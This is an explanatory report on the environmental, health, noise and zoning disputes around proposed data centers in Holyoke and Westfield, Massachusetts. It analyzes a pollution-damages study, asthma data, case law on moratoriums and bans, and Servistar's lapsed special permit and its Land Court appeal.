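In April, WBUR reported that Harvard researchers had projected up to $99 million a year in health damages from a Virginia data center that complied with state air rules. The figure comes from *Air Quality, Health, and Economic Impacts of the Vantage Data Center Facility* (Cork and Dominici, 2026). Cork and Dominici both have positions at Harvard, but they did the study through a consulting firm they founded, for the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group. That arrangement is a reason to check the assumptions, which the study states openly.

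The data center is in Loudoun County. Eight gas turbines supply its power full-time, and it also has 51 diesel generators, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council's *New Study Highlights Public Health Impacts of Gas Turbine-Powered Data Centers*.

Cork and Dominici started from the most pollution the facility's permit allows in a year, including 56.5 tons of fine particles and 95 tons of nitrogen oxides. They used the computer model InMAP to estimate how the pollution would spread and how some of the gases would turn into particles downwind. They then entered the same emissions into COBRA, a federal model that estimates illnesses and deaths and puts a dollar value on them.

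The result was 3.4 to 6.5 additional premature deaths a year and $53 million to $99 million in damages. Nearly all of the damages come from the deaths, which are valued at about $14.5 million each. The range comes from two estimates of how deadly fine particles are, and does not include uncertainty about how much the plant will run. The damages would be lower if the plant emitted less than its permit allows.

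The increase in pollution for any one person was small. In Sterling, the most affected community, it was 0.137 micrograms per cubic meter, compared with a federal limit of 9 for pollution from all sources. The damages were large because many people live nearby. About 2.5 million people were in areas where the increase was above 0.01 micrograms per cubic meter. Cork made the same point in *Analyzing air pollution health, economic risks from AI data centers*, an interview for the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

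The study is good evidence against running a data center on its own gas turbines in a crowded region. It has little bearing on Chestnut River, which planned to buy power from the grid. Eight backup generators on Markley's schedule would emit about 1 percent of the nitrogen oxides and less than 0.1 percent of the particles that the Virginia permit allows. The study would be highly relevant to Servistar if the campus ever ran on its own gas generators.

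### Asthma in Holyoke

Councilor Israel Rivera argued that people in Holyoke's lower wards already lived with industry and high asthma rates. Across the city as a whole, 27.2 percent of students from kindergarten through eighth grade had asthma in the 2011–12 school year, compared with 11.9 percent statewide, according to the Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *The Facts About Pediatric Asthma in Holyoke*.

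From 2008 to 2012, Hispanic children and teenagers in Holyoke went to the emergency room for asthma at a rate of 281 visits per 10,000 a year. The rate was 95 for white children in Holyoke and 151 for Hispanic children statewide.

The fact sheet has no figures for individual wards. The Flats is poor and heavily Latino, so its asthma rate is likely at least as high as the city's, but this can't be confirmed from citywide figures. Those figures are also more than a decade old. Outdoor air is only part of the cause. The department also lists mold, pests, tobacco smoke and gas among the triggers, and the Pioneer Valley Asthma Coalition points to old, poorly maintained housing.

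The same pollution does more harm where more people are already sick. If a new source raised emergency visits for asthma by 1 percent, there would be almost three more visits a year per 10,000 Hispanic children in Holyoke, compared with half a visit per 10,000 white children statewide, whose rate was 50 visits per 10,000.

This is a good reason to set stricter conditions in the Flats than elsewhere, but it does not make a very small source dangerous. A warehouse with diesel trucks coming and going all day might well be worse for children's lungs than generators that run about six hours a year.

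Rivera also argued about fairness, which depends less on the amount of pollution. The university computing center is already in the Flats, and Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputer is next to the substation that Chestnut River hoped to use. Residents could reasonably object to another data center even if its exhaust was nearly harmless.

In Westfield, Mello was concerned that mountains trap polluted air over the city. The city could reduce this risk by forbidding generator tests on days with poor air quality, but that would not help during a long blackout, when all the generators might run for days.

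### Noise

Jake Fortes, whose house borders the Markley site in Lowell, compared its constant rumbling to an idling jet. He told WBUR that the sound of the cooling systems came through his walls and told Boston 25 News about "constant sleepless nights."

According to RTL Today, Markley says its generators produce about 44 decibels during weekly tests, quieter than a soft conversation three feet away. Siegel heard them during a tour in July and described the hum as "audible, but not deafening." Company representatives told him the generators would never be louder than that.

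Fortes complained mainly about cooling equipment that runs day and night, which none of this addresses. Markley says it has spent more than $5 million on making its chillers quieter, which suggests that the noise was a problem at some point. The 44-decibel figure means little without the location of the measurement. Massachusetts generally limits a facility to 10 decibels above the background sound level, so a sound that nobody notices on a busy afternoon can break the rule at night. Residents have filed a class action over the noise, and Markley denies their allegations.

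Castle told the news agency AFP, in a story RTL Today carried, that fumes and dust had also kept her out of her yard. Construction was under way behind the fence when she spoke, so some of it may have come from building equipment rather than the data center's normal operation. But a site that keeps expanding can expose its neighbors to construction dust for years.

Marshall said noise would not be a significant issue in Holyoke because the facility was small and deep in an industrial area, WAMC reported. The thick walls of an old mill would muffle the servers, but cooling fans have to be outdoors or open to the air. If Chestnut River had relied on fans to save water, it would have needed more of them. The company would have had to measure the distance to the nearest bedrooms and the sound level there at night.

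Servistar filed a sound study in 2021. Corey said it covered rooftop chillers, generators and the substation and showed that the campus would meet state and city rules. But the company had not designed the cooling system, so the study must have relied on assumptions about the chillers. Westfield would need a new study based on the equipment Servistar buys.

### Which concerns fit which project

The strongest concerns about the Holyoke mill were noise at nearby homes and the burden on the Flats. Concerns about drinking water were weaker, because Holyoke's water comes from reservoirs well away from Water Street, and a spill at the mill would threaten the river instead. The company would have reused an existing building, clearing little or no land.

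Servistar would disturb 58 acres and cover about a third of its site with buildings and pavement. It dropped an eleventh building from its plan to leave a passage for Eastern box turtles, a species of special concern in Massachusetts, but neighbors would still lose woods that they see as a buffer against truck exhaust. The size of the campus also creates problems with fuel tanks near the aquifer and the testing of 130 generators. Careful engineering could reduce the risks from the tanks and exhaust, but it could not prevent the loss of the woods.

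Some questions cannot be answered until a developer produces a design, including whether the Chestnut River data center would have used 250,000 gallons of water a day or almost none, and whether Servistar's gas generators would ever run full-time. Neither company has said exactly which cooling and fire-suppression chemicals it would use, or shown how loud its actual equipment would be at night. A city could require this information before it votes on a permit, along with binding limits on water use, generator testing and nighttime noise.

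## Whether a ban or a moratorium would survive in court

Before Holyoke voted in June, Council President Tessa Murphy-Romboletti argued that a moratorium would be easier to defend in court than a ban. The city's law department had pointed out that the state attorney general approved another community's data center moratorium because it was "limited in scope and duration." A moratorium is probably safer, but the attorney general's decision is weak evidence against a ban, because the office seems to have approved a ban along with the moratorium.

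### The attorney general's decision

Murphy-Romboletti's post, which WAMC quoted, did not name the other community, but it was almost certainly Shutesbury. Only Lowell and Shutesbury had data center moratoriums in force at the end of April, according to *Massachusetts Moratoria*, and the attorney general does not review the ordinances of cities like Lowell.

The attorney general's office approved Shutesbury's measure in January 2026. The measure's temporary halt, which gave planners until June to write regulations, fits the law department's description well. But the text the town posted is headed "Moratorium and Prohibition on Data Centers," and the prohibition has no end date.

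According to minutes of a September 2025 hearing by the Shutesbury Planning Board (2025), someone suggested that a moratorium would be appropriate but a prohibition would not. The board revised the proposal after hearing from the town's lawyer, but the version that voters adopted still included both.

The approval does not prove that a permanent ban is legal. The attorney general's office checks only whether a by-law conflicts with state law or the constitution, which it called a "limited power" in a decision on battery storage in Carver. The office may also have paid little attention to the prohibition because the town planned to replace it within months.

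Other decisions by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office give a better idea of what it expects from a moratorium. In 2024 it let South Hadley delay multifamily housing in a business district until June 2025 while the town wrote design guidelines. In a separate decision, it rejected three solar moratoriums from Worthington because they were too vague about timeframe and scope, the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported.

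Solar projects also have a protection under the Zoning Act that data centers lack, so the state's rejections of local solar restrictions are poor precedents for a suit against Holyoke. Section 3 of the act bars communities from prohibiting or unreasonably regulating solar energy systems unless public health, safety or welfare requires it. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2022) rejected a Wareham by-law partly because the town had shown no public interest strong enough to outweigh the need for solar power. In March 2026 it rejected Blandford's moratorium on solar and batteries, the latest of a growing number of such decisions, according to Foley Hoag's *Massachusetts AGO Rejects Yet Another Municipal Solar and Battery Storage Moratorium*.

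### Who reviews a city's zoning

A town's zoning by-law needs the attorney general's approval, but a city's ordinance does not. In its *Memorandum of Decision on Cross Motions for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026), the Land Court, a state court that hears property disputes, upheld the attorney general's power to review town by-laws. She had rejected a battery storage by-law from Wendell, partly because the town adopted it without following the procedure for zoning.

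No state official has reviewed the Holyoke and Westfield ordinances the way the attorney general reviews by-laws. This makes it easier for a city to adopt a legally risky rule, which stays in force unless someone sues and wins. But it also means the city has no state approval to cite in court. Courts give the attorney general's opinions on by-laws significant deference, although they are not binding, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra.

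State law lets a landowner ask the Land Court to decide whether a zoning rule that applies to the land is valid. In Holyoke, Green Thumb Industries, which owns the Water Street mill, is the clearest candidate to bring such a case. Chestnut River might have trouble suing unless it bought the property or joined with the owner.

A landowner can bring such a case many years after the vote, but the deadline for complaints about procedure is much shorter. My Southborough reported that opponents of Southborough's new zoning had 90 days to claim it was invalid. If a similar deadline applied in Holyoke, it passed in the fall, so it is probably too late to sue over Councilor Linda Vacon's complaints about how the council handled the ban.

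### Chilmark's temporary limit

The state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, set out the basic test for zoning limits in *Sturges v. Chilmark* (1980). Chilmark, a town of about 400 people on Martha's Vineyard, worried that rapid building would damage its water supply and overload its soil with sewage. In 1976 it limited building permits to a tenth of the lots in a new subdivision each year for ten years. Two landowners sued, and the Land Court ruled for them because the town had offered no expert evidence that its soil was a problem.

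The Supreme Judicial Court reversed that ruling. It held that a zoning rule is unconstitutional only if it is "clearly arbitrary and unreasonable" and has no substantial relation to public health, safety, morals or general welfare. The rule stands if its reasonableness is "fairly debatable." The landowner has the burden of proof, and the community can defend the rule with reasons nobody mentioned when adopting it.

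Chilmark had adopted the limit to get time to study its soil, so it only had to show specific, tangible concerns that made a delay reasonable. It did not have to prove that the soil was bad.

The test is easy to pass, but communities sometimes fail it. The court cited a 1964 case in which it had refused to let the town of Sharon require lots of 100,000 square feet, more than two acres, on an owner's land. Sharon's interest in leaving land in its natural state did not justify the requirement.

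### Hadley's permanent limit

Hadley, a farming town north of Holyoke, adopted a similar limit in 1988 but gave it no end date. Martha Zuckerman owned about 66 acres there, enough for roughly forty houses, and the by-law let her build only four a year. She sued in 2000. When the court decided *Martha W. Zuckerman vs. Town of Hadley* in 2004, the limit was more than fifteen years old, and Hadley had still not adopted many of the measures its own planning studies recommended.

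The court unanimously struck the limit down, writing that a town could give itself "breathing room" but could not turn that into "a choke hold against further growth." A town may slow its growth for a reasonable time while it plans, but not indefinitely, because an indefinite limit pushes new residents and the cost of serving them onto its neighbors.

The two rulings also mention cases from Arlington and Barnstable.

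| Community and year of ruling | Limit | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arlington, 1975 | No new apartment buildings in some districts | Two years | Upheld |
| Chilmark, 1980 | One-tenth of a subdivision's lots each year | Ten years per subdivision | Upheld |
| Hadley, 2004 | One-tenth of the houses allowed on a large property each year | No end date | Struck down |
| Barnstable, 2004 | Cap on building | Permanent | Upheld |

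Barnstable's cap survived because the whole town sits above an aquifer that is the region's only source of drinking water, and because a regional commission created by the Legislature had adopted the cap. The court described these circumstances as unusual.

### Holyoke's ban

Holyoke's ban differs from the Hadley by-law that the court struck down in *Zuckerman*, although neither has an end date. The by-law controlled when owners could build something the zoning already allowed, whereas Holyoke's ordinance controls what they can build at all. The court drew this distinction when it described Hadley's by-law as a restriction "not on how land ultimately may be used, but on when." Ordinary use restrictions have no end date, so a city that forbids slaughterhouses downtown does not have to reconsider the rule every two years.

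The court was also worried about people who needed homes. It quoted an older ruling that a town cannot use zoning to keep out "thrifty and respectable citizens" who want to live there. That concern is hard to apply to a data center. In *Sturges*, the court was more tolerant of Chilmark's limit partly because it mostly delayed vacation homes, and there is even less reason for sympathy toward a commercial data center.

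A challenger could answer that Holyoke's ban is really a moratorium without a deadline. Councilor Meg Magrath-Smith described the plan as banning data centers first, then studying the issue and perhaps writing a narrower rule. That sounds much like the temporary limits on growth discussed in *Zuckerman*, which the court said must have a time limit or be clearly tied to a particular planning process.

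The council approved a study committee in October, which gives the city some evidence of a planning process. The city could also argue that an ordinary use restriction does not become illegal just because a councilor hopes to replace it with a better one. The second argument is stronger because it would hold up even if the committee accomplished nothing.

The ban's breadth is harder to defend. It applies to data centers of any size in every district, so it would exclude even a small, quiet one in an industrial area far from any home. Neither *Sturges* nor *Zuckerman* settles whether a city can ban a lawful business everywhere within its borders. A challenger could also point out that the university computing center has run since 2012 without much trouble, and present evidence that a 20 MW data center in an old mill would do little harm.

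Holyoke would only have to show that reasonable people could disagree about whether the project was dangerous, and the noise of cooling fans and the existing industrial burden on the Flats would probably be enough. The city would do better to rely on these concerns than on taxes or its budget, because *Zuckerman* rejected fiscal management as a basis for limiting growth indefinitely. A challenger would probably argue that concerns about electric rates should be treated the same way, even though rates are not taxes.

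The challenger might also cite the concern about neighboring towns in *Zuckerman*, since a data center that Holyoke refuses may go elsewhere in the region. This argument would be more persuasive if the state wanted every city to accept data centers, but Governor Healey has told developers that the state will refuse large projects that lack their host community's consent.

The ban would probably survive in court. A landowner might do better by arguing only that the ban is unreasonable for one property, because the court could accept that without deciding whether a city can ban data centers in general.

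This also suggests that Westfield Councilor Kristen Mello was too pessimistic when she said that neither her council nor the Planning Board could ban anything. Zoning codes routinely forbid uses. Her claim would be more defensible if she meant that a citywide ban on a lawful business carries some legal risk.

### Westfield's moratorium

Westfield's moratorium is close to what the court approved in *Sturges*. It lasts 365 days, half as long as Arlington's pause on apartments. Mello gave specific reasons for it, including the aquifer and the way mountains trap polluted air. The city did not need to finish its research before adopting a temporary halt.

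The most vulnerable part is the clause that lets the Board of Health extend the moratorium. Under *Zuckerman*, an extension can last only as long as the community reasonably needs to finish its planning, so repeated or open-ended extensions could fail in court. A developer could also argue that only the City Council can extend a zoning rule, by the two-thirds vote that the Zoning Act requires for an amendment.

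Westfield's lack of visible progress could also become a problem. Hadley lost partly because it commissioned studies and then failed to carry out many of their recommendations. Westfield's inactivity has lasted only a few months, compared with fifteen years in Hadley, but the city would have a harder time justifying a second year if it had done little during the first.

A developer has little reason to sue during the first year, since most would find it cheaper to wait. Westfield's moratorium is due to expire in July 2027, while Zuckerman waited more than four years for a final ruling.

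### The exemption for the university center

A commercial developer could argue that Holyoke's ban is unequal treatment because it exempts the university computing center. The Zoning Act requires a city to apply the same rules to each kind of use within a district, and courts are suspicious of zoning that singles out one property for a special benefit.

The city's simplest defense of the exemption is that Holyoke could hardly have closed a center that already existed. That does not fully explain the exemption, because the center was reportedly using only about 5 MW and is now allowed to draw up to 12 MW. A new company could not open a 5 MW data center on the same street.

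The center's nonprofit, academic status is a better justification for the exemption. Section 3 of the Zoning Act, which also protects solar power, limits how far a city can restrict land that nonprofit educational corporations use for educational purposes. The universities could argue that this protection covers their computing center. If they are right, Holyoke had a legal reason to treat it differently from a commercial data center, and the 12 MW limit might be more open to challenge than the exemption.

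Even if a developer won this argument, it might gain nothing, because the court could strike Holyoke's exemption for the university center and leave the ban in place. The landowners in *Sturges* faced a similar problem when they also challenged a by-law that let young, long-term residents build on undersized lots. They asked the court to remove the age and residency conditions so that anyone could use the exception. The court refused because Chilmark would never have adopted the exception without those conditions.

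To have the whole ordinance struck down, the developer would have to persuade the court that the council would not have passed the ban without the exemption. The argument has some support, since the ban got exactly the nine votes it needed and some councilors had been worried about existing data centers. But most of the nine councilors who voted for it seemed determined to pass a ban in some form.

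### Lawsuits so far

Nobody appears to have sued over Holyoke's ban as of early December 2026. Chestnut River said it would look for sites in other cities, and Green Thumb would have to pay for a lawsuit without knowing whether it could find another data center developer for the mill.

There is also no sign of a suit against Westfield's moratorium. Servistar's Land Court appeal concerns the city's refusal to extend its permit. The August court order that paused a data center expansion in Lowell depended on whether opponents had been properly heard, so it does not help predict how a judge would rule on a ban.

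Law360's *AI Land Use Fights Are Just Getting Started In Mass* reported in September that disputes over data center zoning would probably go to the courts and the Legislature in the coming years.

### State and federal overrides

The Legislature could override either measure without a court ruling. Cities have broad zoning powers in Massachusetts, but only within the limits of state law. If legislators gave data centers the same protection as solar power, Holyoke would have to show that public health, safety or welfare required its ban. Westfield's moratorium would probably be hard to defend too, since the attorney general has repeatedly rejected even temporary halts on solar.

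None of the main state proposals would do this. In the Massachusetts Legislature, an amendment by Senator Michael Moore and six colleagues, *Data Center Moratorium and Coordination Council*, would instead have barred the state and its municipalities from accepting applications or issuing permits for data centers of 20 MW or more before November 1, 2027. It would have covered both Chestnut River's project and Servistar's, but it had not become law by early December.

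In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year moratorium on discretionary environmental permits for data centers above 50 MW, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. In Massachusetts, Governor Maura Healey's policies do not change local zoning, and her June framework supplements local rules.

State regulators can already exempt utility companies' major infrastructure, such as substations and transmission lines, from local zoning, as the attorney general's office reminded Southborough. An ordinary data center company is not a utility, so this power would not exempt its server building from Holyoke's ban, though it might help a utility build a substation nearby.

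Congress could also pass a law that overrides local restrictions on data centers. The AI Now Institute wants any federal moratorium to include a clause preserving stricter state and local rules, so that it does not accidentally weaken them. The federal energy commission's claim of exclusive authority in its June orders concerns electricity rates and would not force a city to accept a data center. But federal agencies generally do not have to follow local zoning on federal land, so neither city could count on its ordinance to stop a data center there.

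## The Servistar project: a data center approved before the moratorium

Servistar Realties had the only data center project pending in Westfield in June 2026. The moratorium did not apply to it because the company already held a special permit, but that permit was due to lapse in October. The Planning Board refused to extend it, and Servistar has asked the Land Court to review the refusal.

### The 2021 plan

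Servistar has three equal members, Erik Bartone, Paul Corey and John Fonfara, who all come from Connecticut's energy business, according to The Shoestring. Fonfara is also a Connecticut state senator. In 2021 they proposed ten buildings, each 86 feet tall, on a 16-parcel site, and estimated the cost at $2.7 billion.

The site lies in two industrial districts. In its October 2021 report, the Westfield Planning Board found that the project fit the city's zoning but would need site plan approval and "non-use-related" special permits. The board therefore seems to have treated a data center as an allowed use there. The special permits presumably covered other matters, such as the size of the buildings.

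The board unanimously approved the special permit and site plan on October 19, 2021. The Westfield News reported that Bartone expected to break ground in the fall of 2023, starting with the high-voltage equipment that would connect the campus to the grid.

City Planner Jay Vinskey has since told The Reminder that the special permit was for phase 1. If that phase includes only some of the ten buildings, Servistar would need further permits for the rest, and those permits would have to follow the zoning in effect at that time.

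### How much power the campus would draw

The planning documents for the ten buildings give a "critical IT electric load" of 18 to 42 MW, according to The Shoestring. Critical IT load is the power for the servers, excluding cooling. The range could refer to each building or to the whole campus, but only the per-building figure is consistent with the rest of the plan.

The buildings would have 2.7 million square feet of floor space. If all the buildings shared 42 MW, the servers would use about 16 watts per square foot, which is closer to the power use of an office building than that of a data center. If each building had 42 MW, the servers would use about 156 watts per square foot.

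The backup generators also suggest that each building, rather than the whole campus, would need 42 MW. If the whole campus needed only 42 MW, each of the twelve generators carrying a building's load would have to produce about 0.35 MW, and even the smallest planned fuel tank would last roughly 11 days. At 42 MW per building, the same tank would last about a day, which is a much more ordinary reserve.

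The Shoestring also treats the figure as a load per building in its estimate of the campus's demand. On that basis, the servers would need 180 to 420 MW once the campus is fully built, not counting cooling.

### The years without construction

After the 2021 vote, the city mailed Servistar its permit, and the envelope came back marked "refused." Someone later emailed a copy to the company's members. City records that The Shoestring obtained in late 2025 showed no later contact between the developers and the city. The returned envelope probably had no legal effect, because state law requires a board to mail notice of its decision but does not require the applicant to accept it.

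Servistar had told officials that it would apply for state environmental review in January 2022. It never did, and in February it withdrew from the study of the grid improvements it needed.

Servistar spent $180,000 on lobbying at the State House from 2022 to 2024. In 2022, Servistar and its consultant, the Westmass Area Development Corporation, were the only organizations to report lobbying on a bill to exempt data centers from sales tax. The exemption became law in November 2024. Westmass president Jeff Daley told The Boston Globe that year that "none of this would have moved forward without these tax incentives," and that Servistar was talking with several potential anchor tenants.

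Four months after the exemption passed, Fonfara said the project had been dead for two years because it had no financing, and that he was no longer involved. In August 2025, Daley still said early work could begin within six months, but by December Westmass was no longer under contract.

Fonfara's account fits the record better than Daley's. Nobody has announced a tenant, and the six months passed without any reported work on the site. Fonfara did have some reason to distance himself from the project, since he was seeking to lead Connecticut's utility regulator at the time.

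The state dissolved Servistar's limited liability company because it had failed to file annual reports two years in a row. One article in The Shoestring dated the dissolution to the end of 2024, and another dated it to 2025. A dissolved company can legally do little except sell its assets and wind down until the state reinstates it. A company preparing to spend billions of dollars would normally file its annual reports, but Bartone did not think the lapse would affect the project. He may well be right, since reinstatement is possible.

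### Servistar's return in June 2026

Servistar reappeared in June 2026, while Westfield was considering the moratorium. It sent the mayor's office an update on the project, and Corey spoke at the council's hearing on June 18.

On the same day, a local contractor named Adam Clarke bought 191 Servistar Industrial Way. He told The Shoestring that he did not know it was one of the lots where Servistar planned to build. Servistar would now have to make a deal with him or redesign that part of the campus. The sale supports Michael Roeder's statement to the council in July that Servistar had not bought the property it needed.

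Kathy Labrie of Big Wood Drive asked at the June hearing whether Servistar was just "a corporate shell" that hoped to sell its permit to the highest bidder. Her suspicion was reasonable, since the company lacked financing and had talked about tenants. Selling the project would be legal and might be the most likely way to get it built, but Westfield could end up dealing with a company it had never evaluated.

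### Why the moratorium did not apply

Corey asked the council on June 18 whether the moratorium covered his project. The Shoestring reported that Council President John Beltrandi would not answer, while The Reminder reported that Councilor Kristen Mello told Corey zoning could not apply retroactively. The accounts can both be right, because Mello gave the general rule but would not discuss whether Servistar would use its permit "in the right amount of time and in the right way."

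The council could not have supplied that part of the answer, which was the part that mattered, because the Planning Board decides on extensions and Servistar had not yet asked for one.

Mello's rule comes from *Section 6* of the state Zoning Act. A new zoning rule does not apply to a special permit that a board issued before the city first published notice of the hearing on that rule. Servistar's permit was more than four years old when the city published its notice.

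But under Section 6, the project must follow later zoning changes unless construction begins within three years after the board issues the permit. For Servistar, the three years ended in October 2024. By June 2026, the company needed another law to protect it from the moratorium.

Richard Labrie, also of Big Wood Drive, thought the city might have another way to stop the project. He told the council that during a moratorium the building inspector could suspend or revoke the building permit at the mayor's request. However, Servistar had no building permit. Westfield's *Special Permits*, the relevant part of its zoning code, lets the Planning Board revoke a special permit if the applicant intentionally gave false or misleading information or repeatedly violated the permit's conditions, but it does not list years of inaction as a reason.

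### The law that added two years

A special permit in Westfield normally lasts three years, so Servistar's would have lapsed on October 19, 2024. The Shoestring attributed the two extra years to a state extension adopted because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Vinskey described it only as a "state-wide two-year blanket permit extension."

The pandemic law cannot be the source. According to JD Supra's *Real Estate Permitting Update*, it covered permits "in effect or existence as of March 10, 2020." Servistar did not get its permit until October 2021.

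The extra years came from the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to strengthening Massachusetts’ economic leadership* (2024). Section 280 adds two years to nearly any state or local development approval that was in effect at any time between January 1, 2023, and January 1, 2025. Special permits and site plan approvals qualify, according to the law firm Nutter (2024).

| | Pandemic law of 2020 | Economic development law of 2024 |
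|---|---|---|
| Permits covered | Those existing on March 10, 2020 | Those in effect between January 1, 2023, and January 1, 2025 |
| Extra time | The length of the state of emergency | Two years |
| Servistar's permit of October 19, 2021 | Not covered | Extended to October 19, 2026 |

Governor Healey signed the 2024 law on November 20, a month after Servistar's original three years had run out. The permit had apparently lapsed, and the law revived it. Nixon Peabody's *The MA Permit Extension Act extends the term of permits and licenses* (2025), a law firm's summary, confirms that the law revives permits that expired during the covered period. The same law also created the sales tax exemption for data centers. The permit extension applied to developers across the state, but Servistar was unusually lucky to benefit from both provisions.

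The law also keeps a project with an extended permit under the local rules that were in effect when it was approved. This provision probably protected Servistar from the June moratorium.

A 2025 ruling by the state Appeals Court supports this reading. Springfield had argued that a wood-burning power plant had to comply with a 2013 zoning change because its developer, Palmer Renewable Energy, had not started building within the time Section 6 allowed. The court disagreed because an earlier permit extension law applied "notwithstanding any general or special law to the contrary," according to National Law Review's *More Good News for Housing Production* (2025). The 2024 law uses the same phrase.

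### Lapse and good cause

Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 9*, a special permit for construction lapses if construction has not begun by the deadline, "except for good cause." Time spent on a court appeal does not count toward the deadline. Vinskey said Servistar had to pull a building permit by the deadline, but both state law and the city's code refer to beginning construction.

By June, Servistar had almost no chance of doing that in time and needed an extension. Vinskey said the company had not sought any wetlands permits, and it had not started state environmental review.

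Neither the state law nor the city's code defines good cause. The term usually means that a diligent permit holder could not have avoided the delay, for example because neighbors sued or a state agency was slow to decide. A board would have more reason to refuse a company that had delayed only to wait for a better market.

Under Westfield's code, the board "may" make an exception for good cause, which suggests that it can refuse even a company with a good reason. The state law doesn't include the word "may", so Servistar could argue in court that if it had good cause, its permit never lapsed, regardless of what the board wanted.

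### The October refusal

Servistar asked for a three-year extension, to about October 2029. Porter reported that the board unanimously rejected the request, finding no good cause for it. *Westfield Planning Board denies permit extension for hyperscale data center project* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the campus had "no path forward" without an extension. That slightly overstated the situation, since the company could still go to court or apply again.

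Servistar's best excuse for the delay is probably the tax exemption. If Daley was right that no tenant would consider Massachusetts without it, the company could not have done much before November 2024. The state then took until May 2026 to open the program and stopped accepting applications in June. Servistar could say that it spent years lobbying for the exemption and that the state caused the delay.

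But Servistar told the Planning Board in 2021 that it would break ground in 2023, when Massachusetts had no such exemption. It also did not apply during the weeks the program was open, and it let its company dissolve. Even if it was waiting for the exemption, it could have filed its annual reports and started on its wetlands permits.

The grid is also only a partial excuse. Servistar cannot carry out the connection study or build the substation itself, but it chose to leave the earlier study in February 2022. If it had stayed and the study had taken two years, the utility's minimum estimate, it could have had results in 2024.

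Servistar could also point to extensions the board has given other developers. The board once extended a special permit for a multifamily development on Lockhouse Road, according to The Westfield News, and it gave another permit holder two more years. These extensions would help Servistar more if those developers had also been out of touch for years, but nothing suggests that they had.

The board had the better case. Servistar had already received five years instead of three, and most of the steps it missed were within its control. A lack of financing might justify a short extension if a lender were nearly ready to sign, but Servistar has not named a lender or a tenant.

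### The Land Court appeal

Porter reported that attorney Seth Stratton filed Servistar's complaint in the Land Court on November 4, naming the Planning Board's members as defendants. The company presumably wants the court to overturn the refusal and either order an extension or send the request back to the board. No ruling had been reported by early December.

The board may first check whether the complaint was on time. State law gives an applicant 20 days to appeal after the board files its decision with the city clerk. A complaint filed on November 4 would be on time only if the board filed its decision on October 15 or later. The board had voted by October 14, but boards often take several days to write up and file a decision, so Servistar probably met the deadline.

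The board could also ask whether Servistar had been reinstated before it sued. If not, the company could probably fix the problem by filing its missing reports, and a judge might be reluctant to end the case over it.

In permit appeals, Massachusetts courts usually hear the evidence for themselves but leave matters of judgment to the local board. They overturn a decision if it rests on a legal mistake or is arbitrary. That favors Westfield, because the board can point to specific things Servistar did not do. The company would have a better chance if it could show that the board refused because residents disliked data centers, without really considering the reasons for the delay.

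The appeal probably does not keep the permit in effect while it is pending. Section 9 does not count time spent on an appeal toward the permit's term, but Servistar's term ended on October 19, more than two weeks before it sued. The company might argue that its extension request, made before the deadline, preserved the permit until a court decides. Otherwise, it has no valid permit to build under unless it wins the appeal.

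### If Servistar wins

Winning would give Servistar more time to use its permit, but Westfield could still argue that the project has to follow the moratorium and any permanent rules that replace it. Section 9 allows extra time for good cause, but Section 6 has no such exception to its three-year limit on protection from new zoning.

Servistar would cite the 2024 law. Under the 2024 law, a project with an extended permit follows the older local rules, and no end date is given for that protection. Nixon Peabody's summary describes the protection as a freeze that lasts unless the permit holder waives it, but does not cover permits that a local board later extends. Westfield could reply that the Legislature added two years to each permit and did not mean to freeze zoning for longer, and either side could win.

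The moratorium may expire before it affects the project. It is due to end in July 2027, and even if Servistar won quickly, it would need most of the time until then for environmental review and wetlands permits. The permanent zoning rules would matter more. If they prohibited a campus of this size, the company might have to go back to court to use the permit it had just won.

The 2024 law would not protect Servistar from Executive Order 658. The law's freeze applies only to local rules, as Nixon Peabody notes, so state agencies could still require a community benefits agreement and new clean power. The building might stay under the order's 25 MW threshold only if it were near the bottom of the planned range, with an 18 MW computing load, and its cooling used little enough power.

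Servistar would still need a grid connection, control of all its land and several billion dollars. An extension might make it easier to raise the money or sell the project, because investors prefer projects that have permits.

### If Servistar loses

If the court upholds the refusal, Servistar will need a new special permit, which the moratorium will block until July 2027. Executive Order 658 would clearly apply to a new application for a campus of the same size.

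Westfield's code could delay the company further. The Planning Board generally cannot approve a special permit application within two years of rejecting it. The board can make an exception only if it finds specific and material changes in the circumstances and all but one of its members consent. Servistar could argue that the rule does not apply because the board refused an extension, not a new permit. If the rule does apply, the board might not be able to approve the campus until late 2028.

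For a new permit, the board would also have to review the project itself again and find that the site is appropriate and that the campus would not harm the neighborhood. In October it had to decide only whether Servistar had a good reason for the delay. The 2021 board made both findings, but the current board would have five more years of evidence about data centers and a much more skeptical public.

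A change in state law in July 2026 could help Servistar or another developer if Westfield is slow to write its permanent rules. To avoid new zoning rules, a developer previously needed a permit before the city published notice of a hearing on them. Now it only needs to have applied for one by then, according to Mead, Talerman & Costa's *An Act Making Appropriations for FY2027 (H. 5555) Zoning Act Amendments* (2026), a law firm's advisory to local officials. The change took effect on July 1, too late for Servistar to avoid the moratorium, because the city had to publish notice of its June hearings before then.

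If the moratorium expires before Westfield publishes notice of a hearing on permanent rules, a developer could apply the next day and claim the right to build under the old zoning. In 2021 the Planning Board found that a ten-building data center campus fit that zoning. The board could still refuse a special permit, but it might have less control over a smaller project that did not need one. Westfield's safest course is to publish the hearing notice before July 7, 2027, even if the council needs a few more months to pass the rules.
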